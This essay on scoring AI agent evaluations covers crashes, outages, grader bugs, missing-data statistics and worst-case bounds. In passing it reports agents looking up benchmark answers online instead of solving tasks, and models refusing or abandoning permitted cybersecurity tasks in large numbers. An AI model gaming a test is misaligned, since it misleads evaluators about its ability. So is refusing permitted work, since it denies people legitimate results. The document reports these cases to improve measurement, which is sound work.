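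A failure is harder to classify when a package server stops responding. Suppose an agent needs a software library, the download fails, and the agent gives up. METR would call the missing library a task bug, whatever the agent did next. Under the test above, the classification depends on whether the agent had another way to do the task. The container might already hold a similar library, or the agent might have been able to write the method itself in 50 lines of code. If other agents did either of these during the same outage, a competent agent could have avoided the failure. No agent could have avoided it if the task needed that exact library and the sandbox blocked every other source.

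A server outage can make a comparison between agents unfair, even if the agent that encountered it should have found another route, because another agent's runs may all have taken place after the server recovered. The evaluator should therefore mark every run during the outage as affected, including those that passed, and judge separately whether the agent responded well.

Rate limits seldom stop a run, but they can slow one model more than another. Suppose a provider allows an account one million tokens a minute, and an evaluator launches ten runs at once. If each run uses 60,000 tokens a minute, the total is 600,000, which is under the limit. A wordier model that uses 150,000 per run needs 1.5 million, so its calls go through at about two thirds of the normal speed. This slowdown is an infrastructure failure even though only the second model exceeded the limit, because an agent cannot see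 how many runs the evaluator has launched, and with six at a time the second model would have stayed under the limit too.

In one of METR's infrastructure bugs, an agent using an interactive session stalls while waiting for its model, and the session expires. Slow API responses also affected METR's work on o1-preview. The agent made some progress on two of seven AI research tasks and scored somewhat below the best public model, but OpenAI notes that API speed issues made the comparison imprecise.

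The last contested case is a harness bug that only one model's output triggers. GPT-4o sometimes added huge amounts of blank space to its output. This was mostly harmless, but METR shows a run in which the blank space fell inside a command and broke the agent completely. Other models don't write like that, so the test seems to point to GPT-4o as the cause. But a more robust harness would have returned an error message and let the model try again, a fix METR considered straightforward. It seems fair to attribute the wasted command to the model and the loss of the run to the harness.

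A formatting error counts as a model failure if the instructions specify the format clearly and the model doesn't follow it, but as a harness failure if the instructions describe the format wrongly or the harness rejects output that follows them. A developer that sells its own model and harness as one product has less justification for separating the two, because its customers would lose the run either way.

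### Runs that end normally with a wrong score

Some failures leave no error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduced HAL, a public leaderboard that tests agents on nine benchmarks, including TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL tested nine models on TAU-bench Airline with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general harness scored 13 points lower.

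*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* traces the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. Agents in the general harness often finished with a message that did not count as an ending, so the grader scored only 51% of their runs, compared with 98% for the other harness. HAL stored the rest as failures. Grading the unscored runs from their saved records, without rerunning any agents, raised the general harness's average from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap.

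Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. But the average also rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on tasks that require a change to a booking. In all 23 recovered passes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change.

GPU faults can be just as hard to see. Many training scripts look for a GPU and fall back to the CPU if they find none, so a run with a broken driver may finish on time with a weaker model. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without a GPU in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with a GPU and 9.1% without one, so an accidental loss of the GPU would not have shown in its score. A current agent that trains larger models would presumably lose more without a GPU, but its lower score would still look like an ordinary result.

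Data and network faults work in a similar way. An interrupted download can leave an agent with half of its training data. A blocked connection can lead it to settle for a smaller pretrained model already on the machine.

The harness can catch many of these faults by running a short script before the agent starts and again after it finishes. The script can time a known calculation on the GPU, try the websites that the agent may use, and compare the data files with stored checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The second check is needed because a GPU may fail partway through a run, for example in the sixth hour. If the files match at the start but not at the end, the agent may have changed them. For faults in grading, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* recommends printing the share of runs that reached the grader beside every score. Readers of HAL's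 table would then have seen "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" and known that about half the runs had not reached the grader.

Neither check catches a grader that runs but gives the wrong answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two such cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, overly strict error margins led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

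### What transcript reviews have found

In 2025, UK AISI published a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then used programs to count and search messages, and finally had another model label some of them.

A simple count of messages revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were variants of a refusal. The model typically entered the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate did not show that the model had never tried nearly a third of the tasks. A search for one standard refusal phrase and for policy warnings found the phrase in 10% of another model's transcripts and a warning in 31%.

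Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped calling tools partway through and wrote long messages declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. UK AISI could not tell how many more tasks these models would have solved with different instructions. It also only spot-checked the labelling model, so the refusal counts from text searches are more reliable than the labels for giving up gradually.

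*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) describes using language models to help inspect logs from 21,730 runs, which had cost about $40,000. The inspection found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, instead of solving the task. It also uncovered a major bug in a TAU-bench harness, but only after HAL's maintainers had paid for expensive runs with it. Reading a few transcripts from a small trial could have saved some of that money.

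An outside researcher separately found the ungraded TAU-bench runs by recomputing the scores, and reported the problem in September 2026. A reader could easily miss it, because the agent does its work, writes a closing message and stops, and only afterwards does the grader fail to grade the run. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and now mark the affected scores as lower bounds.

Kirgis and colleagues re-examined TAU-bench Airline in 2026 using runs from 13 models and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks had an official answer that contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. The rate at which agents succeeded on all of five attempts at a task averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

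The same issue arises in coding benchmarks, for which *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) proposes a classification that separates failures caused by the agent's limitations from those caused by unreliable tests, ambiguous specifications or broken environments. The paper points out that the labels also matter for training, because a model that learns from failures will learn the wrong lesson from a broken task.

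### Hiding the model and reading the passes

Labelling a failure as infrastructure usually raises the agent's score, because the evaluator will then exclude or repeat the run. A reviewer who expects a model to do well may be quicker to blame the infrastructure. METR also worries about the opposite case, where developers want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It treats a drop in score after researchers remove or repeat runs as evidence of manipulation.

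For this reason, reviewers should not know which model produced a run or what it scored. Kirgis and colleagues did part of this in their TAU-bench study. They gave two language models the instructions, log, agent's submission and official answer, but withheld the grader's result, and asked whether the submission deserved to pass. They then checked each question by hand.

Reviewers can recognise a model by its style, which is harder to hide than its name. In UK AISI's review, one model used idioms or emotional language in about 30% of its messages, and another left more than 75% of its comments blank. Anyone who had read a few transcripts from either model would recognise it. This is another reason to settle as many cases as possible from exit codes and system logs, which show much less of a model's style. Hiding the score helps most with runs that ended normally and does little for a run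 that obviously crashed.

Reviewers should read successful runs as well as failures. Suppose a slow disk affects 20 of 100 runs but doesn't change any result. Fifty of the 100 runs pass, including 10 of the 20 affected runs. Excluding all affected runs gives 40/80 = 50%, the same as before. A reviewer who reads only the failures will find ten runs with a slow disk, exclude those and report 50/90 = 55.6%, which is 5.6 points too high.

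Reading only failures also misses undeserved passes, such as the runs in which agents looked up the answers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a problem occurs among passes and among failures before drawing conclusions about its effect. The slow disk would appear in 20% of both groups, which suggests that it didn't cause the failures.

The researchers' own TAU-bench result may be mildly biased in this way. They developed the judges' instructions partly on tasks that almost every agent failed, so the judges may have been better at spotting errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails would also raise the average even if the tasks were sound. Checking by hand makes it likely that most of the 25 tasks were faulty, but some of the rise from 20.8% to 40.0% could come from how the researchers searched for faulty tasks.

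Evaluators can review every run that the harness flags, plus a random sample of runs that ended normally, including both passes and failures. Two people can independently label some of the same runs to measure how often they agree. Language models can label the rest cheaply. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, and got more reliable labels when the model read one message at a time. Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing such labels with human ones on transcripts that nobody used while writing the labelling instructions.

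It will still be unclear why some runs stopped, for instance because the container disappeared along with its logs. Reviewers need an "unknown" label for these runs, because otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses would raise or lower the score without evidence.

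## Excluding failed runs or scoring them as zero

Scoring failed runs as zero measures how often the agent and its infrastructure together produce a success, so the same agent scores lower on a less reliable cluster. Excluding failed runs measures how often the agent succeeds in the runs that finish. This equals the agent's success rate on working infrastructure only if a run's chance of finishing is unrelated to whether it would have succeeded.

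Some algebra shows how far each rule can go wrong. Let p be the agent's success rate on working infrastructure, s₁ the chance that a run survives if it was going to succeed, and s₀ the chance that it survives if it was going to fail. With enough runs:

- zero-scoring gives p × s₁
- exclusion gives p × s₁ / (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀)

If s₁ and s₀ are equal, they cancel and exclusion gives exactly p. Exclusion overestimates p if crashes are more likely to hit runs that would have failed, and underestimates it if they are more likely to hit runs that would have succeeded. Scoring crashed runs as zero can never give more than p.

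Suppose the agent's success rate without crashes, p, is 50%, and that 90% of the would-be successes survive but only 60% of the would-be failures do. Scoring crashed runs as zero gives 45%, while excluding them gives 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Excluding crashes to be fair to the agent would therefore make the estimate less accurate than scoring them as zero. It is realistic for would-be failures to crash more often, since Anthropic found that most of the runs killed under its strictest memory limit would have failed anyway.

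### Three ways for data to go missing

The statistical vocabulary for this problem goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The online textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains Rubin's three categories using the example of a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading.

Data are "missing completely at random" if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when some weights go unrecorded because the scale's batteries ran out. This would be true of an evaluation if a storage fault wiped a random tenth of the result files after all the runs had finished. It wouldn't be true after a power cut, which is more likely to interrupt a 24-hour run than a one-hour run.

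Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing is the same only within groups that the analyst can identify. A weighing scale might fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but if the analyst knows which surface was used, the missing readings cause little trouble. In an evaluation, the term would apply if runs crashed more often on some tasks than on others, but crashes within each task were unrelated to how well the run was going.

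Data are "missing not at random" if they are neither missing completely at random nor missing at random. For example, a scale may fail more often for heavier objects, so the missing weights differ from the recorded ones in a way that the analyst can't see. Similarly, an agent may choose a bad approach that also uses a lot of memory, which makes the run more likely to crash, and the missing score would probably have been low.

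Excluding crashed runs is sound when they are missing completely at random. When they are missing at random, the evaluator has to compare similar runs, for example by computing a success rate for each task before averaging. When they are missing not at random, neither excluding them nor comparing similar runs removes the bias. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, a guide from a network of political scientists, simulates experiments on 2,000 subjects with a true treatment effect of 0.5. The estimates are correct on average if subjects go missing independently of their outcomes, but biased if subjects with high outcomes are more likely to go missing.

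The surviving data can't show which of these situations applies. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, note that no test can establish whether data are missing at random or not at random. Evaluators of AI agents are better placed than most researchers to deal with this problem, because their logs often show why a run failed and they can usually rerun the same task.

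Some researchers too readily assume the easiest case, that data are missing completely at random. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three categories of missing data, but its examples of this one are empty responses due to slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals. Refusals are not missing completely at random, because they depend on the model and the content of the question, as the safety stops in *Accelerate Bench* did. Rate limits may not be either, since wordier models hit them more often.

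### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients stop taking a trial drug. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group, whether or not they followed the treatment. A per-protocol analysis resembles excluding crashed runs because it keeps only the patients who completed their assigned treatment without major deviations. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) describes restricting the data in this way as a known source of bias.

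In a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take additional medicines, and 19.7% of the placebo group did so, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest dose. Dropping everyone who took additional medicines would remove many of the patients who were doing badly, mostly from the placebo group, and make the placebo look better than it was. An evaluator who drops crashed runs can make the same mistake if one agent crashes more than another because its approach is worse.

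Intention-to-treat is an inexact match for zero-scoring, because doctors can still measure the blood sugar of a patient who has stopped taking a drug, whereas a crashed run may have no outcome at all. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) describes a closer equivalent, called a composite strategy, which builds an event such as stopping treatment into the definition of the outcome. A patient who stops because of side effects can then count as a failure, as a crashed run does under zero-scoring.

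The guidance also describes a hypothetical strategy, in which the analyst estimates what the outcome would have been if the event had not happened. Evaluators who exclude crashes usually want to know this. FDA asks researchers to state exactly which scenario they are imagining and why it matters. This is easy for an API outage, where the scenario is the same run with a working API. If an agent ran out of memory, the scenario is much harder to specify, because the evaluator has to decide whether to imagine a larger machine or an agent that writes better code. FDA similarly notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the drug could not have helped them.

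### How run length changes the score

Even when faults occur independently of what the agent is doing, they are more likely to interrupt longer runs. If faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that a run of t hours finishes without one is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.02 per hour, or one fault every 50 hours on average, that probability is 98.0% for a 1-hour run, 85.2% for an 8-hour run and 61.9% for a 24-hour run.

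Zero-scoring therefore penalises agents that work for longer, and the penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A always takes 2 hours and agent B always uses the full 24:

| | Success rate on working infrastructure | Chance of surviving | Zero-scoring | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (2 hours) | 45% | 96.1% | 43.2% | 45% |
| Agent B (24 hours) | 50% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

Agent B is better at the task but scores 12 points lower. More runs would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

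Exclusion gives the right answers in this table, but only because all of an agent's runs last equally long. Suppose instead that agent B takes 24 hours to succeed but gives up after 2 hours on the runs it fails. Out of 100 planned runs, about 31 of the 50 that would have succeeded survive, along with 48 of the 50 that would have failed. Exclusion then gives a success rate of 31/79, or about 39%, when the true rate is 50%. If the successes take 2 hours and the failures take 24, exclusion gives about 61%.

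The hardware faults in this example occur regardless of what the agent does, but excluding the lost runs still distorts the score. The score is 11 points too low if the agent fails by declaring tasks impossible and stopping early, and 11 points too high if it fails by running until the deadline. Scores that are too high may be the more common problem on benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where most failed attempts ended in a timeout.

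### Crashes that the agent causes

Exclusion misleads most when the agent itself causes the crashes. Suppose an agent runs out of memory in 30 of 100 runs because it loads whole datasets without checking their size, and succeeds in 42 of the other 70. Excluding the crashed runs gives a success rate of 42/70 = 60%, while scoring them as zero gives 42%. The agent achieves 42% on the machine its instructions specified, and the 60% figure describes a hypothetical agent that never makes the memory mistake but is otherwise identical.

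Most evaluators who want to measure the agent's own ability should therefore exclude infrastructure failures and score agent-caused failures as zero. If a network outage had destroyed 10 more runs by the same agent, the evaluator would drop those 10, score the 30 memory crashes as zero and still report 42/100.

MASEval's *Exception Handling*, the documentation of a software library for benchmarking agents, recommends excluding tasks that failed because of faults the agent did not cause. In its example, the agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and 8 are excluded, so its score is 60/92 = 65.2% instead of 60%.

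Two of MASEval's suggestions would suit research agents badly. The first is to use input checking to decide whether the agent or the infrastructure is at fault. If the agent passes the wrong type of input to a tool, the agent is at fault, but if the input passes the check and the tool then fails, the infrastructure is. That makes sense for a tool that looks up a customer in a database. But a research agent's main tool runs arbitrary code, and a script that loads a 500 GB dataset is valid input. Applying the rule literally would remove all 30 memory crashes from the denominator.

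MASEval also excludes tasks that exceed their deadline. That is reasonable if the deadline is an infrastructure timeout. But if it is the task time limit, an agent that solves the easy problems quickly and runs out of time on the hard ones would be scored only on the easy ones.

### Lost runs and the mix of tasks

Long tasks tend to be harder, and their runs are more likely to crash, so excluding crashed runs can make a benchmark easier without the evaluator noticing. Suppose an evaluator plans ten runs on a short task, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and ten on a long task, where it succeeds 20% of the time. All the short runs finish, and eight succeed. Five of the long runs crash for reasons unrelated to the agent's progress, and one of the other five succeeds.

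| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the crashes and pool all runs | 9/15 | 60% |
| Exclude the crashes and average the two tasks | (80% + 20%)/2 | 50% |
| Score the crashes as zero | 9/20 | 45% |

The correct answer is 50%, which is what the agent would have scored if every run had finished. Pooling the runs gives 60% because two thirds of the surviving runs are on the easy task, so worse infrastructure on the hard task raises the score. Averaging the per-task scores prevents this, as long as the crashes within each task are unrelated to the outcome. The average is noisier, though, because the score on the hard task now depends on five runs instead of ten.

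Averaging by task stops working when an agent loses every run on a task. The agent then has no score for that task, and leaving the task out changes the benchmark. Suppose Agent A averages 58% on nine tasks of a ten-task benchmark and loses all its runs on the tenth, which is very hard. Agent B averages 60% on the same nine tasks and 10% on the tenth, for an overall score of 55%. If each agent's score is the average of whatever tasks it has, A leads by 58% to 55%, even though B has the higher average on the nine tasks where both have scores.

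The best remedy is to rerun the missing task. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compare both agents on the nine tasks they share, where B leads by 60% to 58%, and name the missing task beside the result. This comparison is fair, but it covers only nine of the ten tasks. A's score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 52.2%, if it would have failed every run of the tenth task, to 62.2%, if it would have passed them all.

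Which tasks are missing can matter more than how much their absence changes the average score. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark records as if the evaluator had run only some of the tasks, and checks whether the partial results still favor the same agent. A partial score can be close to the final one even when the missing tasks would change which agent wins. For example, if an outage removes every task that needs a GPU, the average might barely change while the comparison loses the tasks on which the agents differ most.

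Scoring a missing task as zero is simpler and keeps the denominator the same for every agent. However, it treats a task the agent never had a proper chance to attempt as one it can't do. This is acceptable if the agent caused all the crashes, but otherwise it can decide the ranking on a small benchmark. If there are only ten tasks, for example, each is worth up to 10 points.

### What Inspect does by default

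An evaluator may be using one of these rules without knowing it, because evaluation software has to do something with a failed run. Inspect is a useful example because its documentation is unusually explicit. Inspect calls each test case a sample, and UK AISI illustrates the treatment of errors with four of them:

| Sample | What happened | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | Yes |
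| 2 | Incorrect answer | Yes |
| 3 | An error occurred | No |
| 4 | The grader model's verdict was unreadable | No |

The reported accuracy is 1/2. Inspect also has a score_on_error option, which grades whatever the agent had produced when an error interrupted it. If sample 3 failed from such an error and the grader marks its partial work as incorrect, the sample is included in the denominator and the accuracy becomes 1/3. Sample 4 is excluded with or without this option.

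According to Inspect's *Handling Errors*, the option is for evaluations in which an error during the agent's work is a meaningful result, such as when an agent crashes halfway through a task. If the provider's content filter stops the model, Inspect by default continues and grades what the agent produced. An evaluator can use a different setting to record the refusal as an error, which normally removes the sample from the denominator. Two evaluators who treat refusals differently could therefore get different accuracies from the same model on the same samples.

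By default, Inspect aborts the whole evaluation at the first error. This prevents silent exclusion but is impractical for 225 runs that each last a day. The evaluator can instead set a tolerance, such as 10% of samples. Nine crashes in 60 runs would exceed it, and Inspect would mark the evaluation as failed.

When an agent attempts a sample more than once, averaging can hide an ungraded attempt. If the agent passes one attempt and the grader returns no verdict on another, Inspect's default averaging gives the sample a full score of 1.0 and reports no unscored samples. The missing verdict still appears in the records of individual attempts, so evaluators have to count unscored runs there. Many other tools make failures harder to find. *Rollout Cards* audited 50 code repositories and found that 31 of the entries dropped failures without any visible counter, while another 11 included them in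 the score without any indication.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who can't tell how the lost runs would have ended can still calculate the range of possible success rates. In the earlier example, an agent had 24 successes, 27 failures and 9 crashes in 60 runs. If all nine crashed runs would have failed, its success rate is 24/60 = 40%. If all nine would have succeeded, it is 33/60 = 55%. The true rate for these 60 runs must lie within this range, whatever caused the crashes.

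The economist Charles Manski developed this idea into a general method for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran had used such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The textbook also describes the bounds on a treatment's effect as conservative, since the range often includes zero.

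For a single success rate, the range of possible values is as wide as the share of runs lost. If nine of 60 runs crash, or 15%, the range is 15 percentage points wide. If an evaluation allows errors in 10% of its runs, the range can be up to 10 points wide. The range can be much wider in more complicated studies. In simulations of experiments where some participants don't follow their assigned treatment, *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) found that the bounds quickly became very wide even with less than 5% of the data missing.

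The range for the difference between two agents is as wide as their individual ranges combined. Suppose a second agent has 30 successes, 24 failures and 6 crashes, so its range is 50% to 60%. The first agent's success rate minus the second's is lowest if all of the first agent's crashed runs would have failed and all of the second's would have succeeded, which gives 40% − 60% = −20 points. In the opposite case, the difference is 55% − 50% = +5 points. The second agent is probably better, but the finished runs alone are not enough to prove it.

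It can be more useful to ask how many lost runs would have to succeed to change the conclusion. The first section compared the same agent, which had 24 successes and nine lost runs, with a rival that had 26 successes in 60 runs and no crashes. The agent would tie if two of its lost runs had succeeded and lead if three had. At the success rate of the 51 runs that finished, about four would have succeeded. The rival's lead under zero-scoring therefore depends on the lost runs being considerably worse than the rest, and the evaluator can check the logs for signs that they were.

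Information about what caused the crashes also narrows the range. Rubinstein and colleagues show how to calculate tighter bounds when some losses are related to the outcome but nobody knows which ones, using an assumed limit on their share. If the evaluator is confident that at most three of the nine crashes had anything to do with how the run was going, the other six should have succeeded at the same 47.1% rate as the finished runs, which adds 2.8 expected successes. The remaining three might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the range shrinks to between 44.7% and 49.7%. The limit of three has to come from evidence such as exit codes, because otherwise the range is narrower only because the evaluator was optimistic.

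None of these ranges accounts for chance, which would make an agent's results vary from one set of 60 runs to another even if nothing crashed. Adding a 95% margin of error below the lower bound and above the upper one widens the range of 40–55% to about 28–68%. In small evaluations, chance can therefore be a bigger source of uncertainty than crashes. More runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the 15 points due to crashes would remain until the crash rate fell.

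The method also requires a score with a fixed minimum and maximum. Pass/fail results and Kaggle medals meet this requirement, but a program's speedup does not unless the evaluator sets a maximum.

### Weighting the runs that survived

An evaluator can try to correct the score instead of giving a range, using finished runs to represent similar runs that crashed. Each finished run gets a weight of one divided by its probability of finishing. In the task-mix example, half of the runs on the long task finished, so each of those counts twice. The weighted success rate is (8 + 2 × 1)/(10 + 2 × 5) = 50%, the same as averaging by task.

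Unlike averaging by task, weighting can also correct for run length. In the earlier example, the agent's successes take 24 hours and its failures take 2. At 0.02 faults per hour, a finished 24-hour run gets a weight of 1/0.619 = 1.62 and a finished 2-hour run gets 1/0.961 = 1.04. The 31 surviving successes then count as about 50 runs, as do the 48 surviving failures, and the estimated success rate goes from 39% back to 50%.

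The evaluator first has to estimate each run's chance of surviving. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes how medical researchers do this for patients who stop providing data during a trial. They use what they know about a patient so far to estimate the chance that the patient, if still present at one visit, will be present at the next, and they multiply these chances together. For agents, each hour of a run could count as a visit, and the known information could include the task, the machine and the memory in use.

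This correction assumes that, at any given moment, runs that look the same in the evaluator's records are equally likely to crash, whether or not they are on the way to success. That is plausible for crashes caused by a failing power supply, but not for memory crashes caused by a bad approach, unless the records capture what made the approach bad. The correction also requires every kind of run to have some chance of surviving, because if no 24-hour run ever finishes, for example, there are no completed 24-hour runs to weight.

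The estimated crash rate must also be roughly right. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model* similarly notes that weighting in medical studies works only if the model of which data go missing is correct. Nine crashes in 450 hours of running give an estimate of 0.02 per hour, but with so few crashes the true rate could easily be from 0.009 to 0.038. An evaluator who used 0.01 in the example above would get a corrected score of 44.5%, about halfway between the uncorrected 39% and the true 50%.

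For an evaluation with a few dozen runs, averaging by task and reporting the worst-case range is probably enough. Weighting by run length becomes more useful with several hundred runs, especially if the agents work for very different lengths of time and, judging by the logs, the failures had causes outside the agents' control.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

Clinical researchers disagree about whether a trial should prioritize one kind of estimate. Troxel and colleagues argued that the main text of a medical paper should contain only intention-to-treat results, which come from following patients whether or not they stayed on treatment. They objected that estimates of what would have happened in other circumstances rely on assumptions nobody can check. Keene and colleagues replied in a commentary that intention-to-treat results also need such assumptions once data are missing, and that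 different readers have different questions.

That reply applies even more strongly to AI evaluations. Scoring lost runs as zero involves no guesswork if the question is how often the agent and infrastructure succeeded together. But using that score to estimate the agent's ability requires the strong assumption that every lost run would have failed. Both figures come from the same runs, so calculating the second takes almost no extra work, though the evaluator still has to decide which one answers their question.

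For ranking agents by ability, the best choice is usually the mixed rule, which excludes infrastructure failures, counts agent-caused failures as zero, and averages by task over the tasks that all the agents have in common. Scoring every failed run as zero would partly rank the agents by how long their runs were and whether they happened to hit outages. If the order of any agents changes within the worst-case bounds, the evaluator can't claim to have shown which of them is better.

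When an evaluation measures a product's reliability, crashes should mostly count as failures, because a customer whose run dies after 20 hours gets no result. But customers don't use the evaluator's infrastructure, so crashes it causes should be excluded. Suppose that in the 60-run example the provider's API caused five of the nine crashes, and a bad disk in the evaluator's cluster caused the other four. Customers would have experienced the API failures too, so those runs stay in the denominator. Removing the four disk failures gives 24/56 = 42.9%. A company testing an agent on the same machines it will use in production should count the disk failures as well.

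Scoring lost runs as zero requires the most care in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score there is reassuring. It understates what the model can do whenever a lost run might have succeeded. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model succeeds in more than 20% of runs on a set of hazardous tasks. The model succeeds in 10 of 60 runs, fails in 41 and loses 9 to crashes. Scoring the lost runs as zero gives 16.7% and excluding them gives 19.6%, both below the threshold. But if all nine would have succeeded, the rate is 19/60 = 31.7%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is above the threshold.

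The upper bound is the relevant number for that decision, at least until the evaluator has replaced the lost runs. Even failures caused by the agent need review in this setting. An agent that runs out of memory might succeed after someone adds one sentence to its instructions, and a person trying to misuse it would have good reason to add that sentence. Refusals need the same review because they are very weak evidence that the model couldn't have done the task.

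## Scoring runs that left partial results

Counting a failed run as zero makes sense on a pass/fail task, because every other failure also scores zero. But many research tasks have continuous scores, where zero can be a perfect result or an impossible one. Zero would be perfect for a language model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. For a speed-up, 1 means the program runs as fast as before, and 0 would mean it never finishes. For AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two groups such as sick and healthy patients, random guessing scores 0.5, so zero would be worse than guessing.

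Many benchmarks rescale their scores to give zero a useful meaning. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, assigns 0 to the starting code and 1 to a reference solution. A run that leaves nothing to grade can then be given 0, on the reasoning that whoever commissioned the work still has the starting code. An agent that makes the code worse can score below 0.

The harness has to fill in the floor score after rescaling. Suppose the starting code has a loss of 4.0 and the reference solution a loss of 3.0, so the rescaled score is 4.0 minus the loss. If the harness records a loss of 0 for a crashed run before rescaling, that run scores 4.0, four times the reference solution's score of 1.0.

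### One crash, five possible scores

Suppose an agent runs five times on a task where the starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. Four runs finish, with scores of 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2. The fifth crashes after six hours. In that run, the agent had saved a model in the third hour that would score 0.8, then switched to another method and saved a model in the fifth hour that would score 0.3.

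| Treatment of the crashed run | Its score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the best saved model | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Leave the run unscored | none | 0.50 (four runs) |
| Grade the last valid model | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Assign the floor score | 0 | 0.40 |
| Assign the worst observed score | −0.2 | 0.36 |

Another agent with a mean of 0.45 over five finished runs would score higher than this agent under the last two treatments and lower under the other three.

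Grading the last valid model comes closest to how most benchmarks treat a run that reaches its deadline. This is fair if the agent knew that the grader would take whatever was in the submission folder. But the agent may not have meant to submit the last file, which could be from a quick test on 1% of the data or a checkpoint that the program had only half written when it stopped.

Grading the best saved model usually favors the crashed run. The four finished runs may also have produced better models before their final ones, but each is graded only on its final model. Picking the highest of several test scores also rewards luck. If a run saved five equally good models and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the five will be about 0.06 too high on average. An evaluator can avoid both problems by grading the model that scored best on the agent's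 own validation data, in finished runs as well as crashed ones.

The floor score is the easiest to apply consistently because it doesn't depend on what the agent saved or how other agents did. But it gives no credit for five hours of useful work. Assigning the worst observed score is harsher, and it makes one agent's result depend on another's. Leaving the run unscored introduces the selection effects described in the previous section.

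If the agent caused the failure, the most defensible rule is probably to grade the submission folder as if the run had finished, and to assign the floor score if the folder holds nothing valid. If the infrastructure caused the crash, a partial score is a less reliable measure of the agent, because the agent might have improved its result in the remaining hours.

### Work saved in the wrong place

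A container can hold valuable work that isn't where the grader looks. In the *PostTrainBench* run where Claude Opus 4.5 cut its training data after a timeout, the agent had, well before the end, a model that solved 28.7% of the programming problems. With 48 minutes left, it started another round of training, which raised the score to 37.3%. In the condensed log, the agent copies a model into the required folder only after that round.

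If the container had crashed during the last round and the agent had made no earlier copy, the grader would have found an empty folder. The floor score would have been about zero, because the untrained model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. A person searching the container could have recovered the 28.7% model. Doing so would be reasonable after a hardware fault, as long as the evaluator does it for every agent. It is harder to justify after a crash the agent caused, because saving a usable result in the right place was part of the instructions.

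Files stored only inside the container are lost when it is removed. If evaluators may need partial results, the harness should copy the submission folder to outside storage at regular intervals. It should keep the previous copy until the new one is complete, so that an interrupted copy doesn't leave only half-written files.

### How Inspect grades an interrupted run

If the evaluator turns on Inspect's score_on_error option and also allows retries, Inspect grades only the last failed attempt. It stores the score alongside the error, so the run remains visible as a failure. The error still counts towards the evaluator's error limit, so Inspect can score every interrupted run and still mark the evaluation as failed.

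The scorer must handle incomplete input, because an interrupted run may have no model output and only part of its message history. A scorer written only for finished answers may itself crash, and Inspect then records an error and no score, as it would with the option switched off.

Dropping runs that the scorer can't process can reward an agent for crashing sooner. Suppose that out of ten runs, six succeed, two fail and two crash. One of the crashed runs left a poor prediction file, which the scorer marks as a failure. The other crashed before writing a file, so the scorer crashes when it tries to open one. That run drops out of the denominator, and the success rate is 6/9 = 66.7%. If the run had written an equally poor file before crashing, the rate would have been 6/10 = 60%.

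To prevent this, the scorer can return the floor score if the file is missing or unreadable. It should do so only when the container is still working. If the scorer can't reach the container, it can't check whether the agent left a good submission, and a floor score would make an infrastructure failure look like the agent's failure.

### Submission rates in MLE-bench

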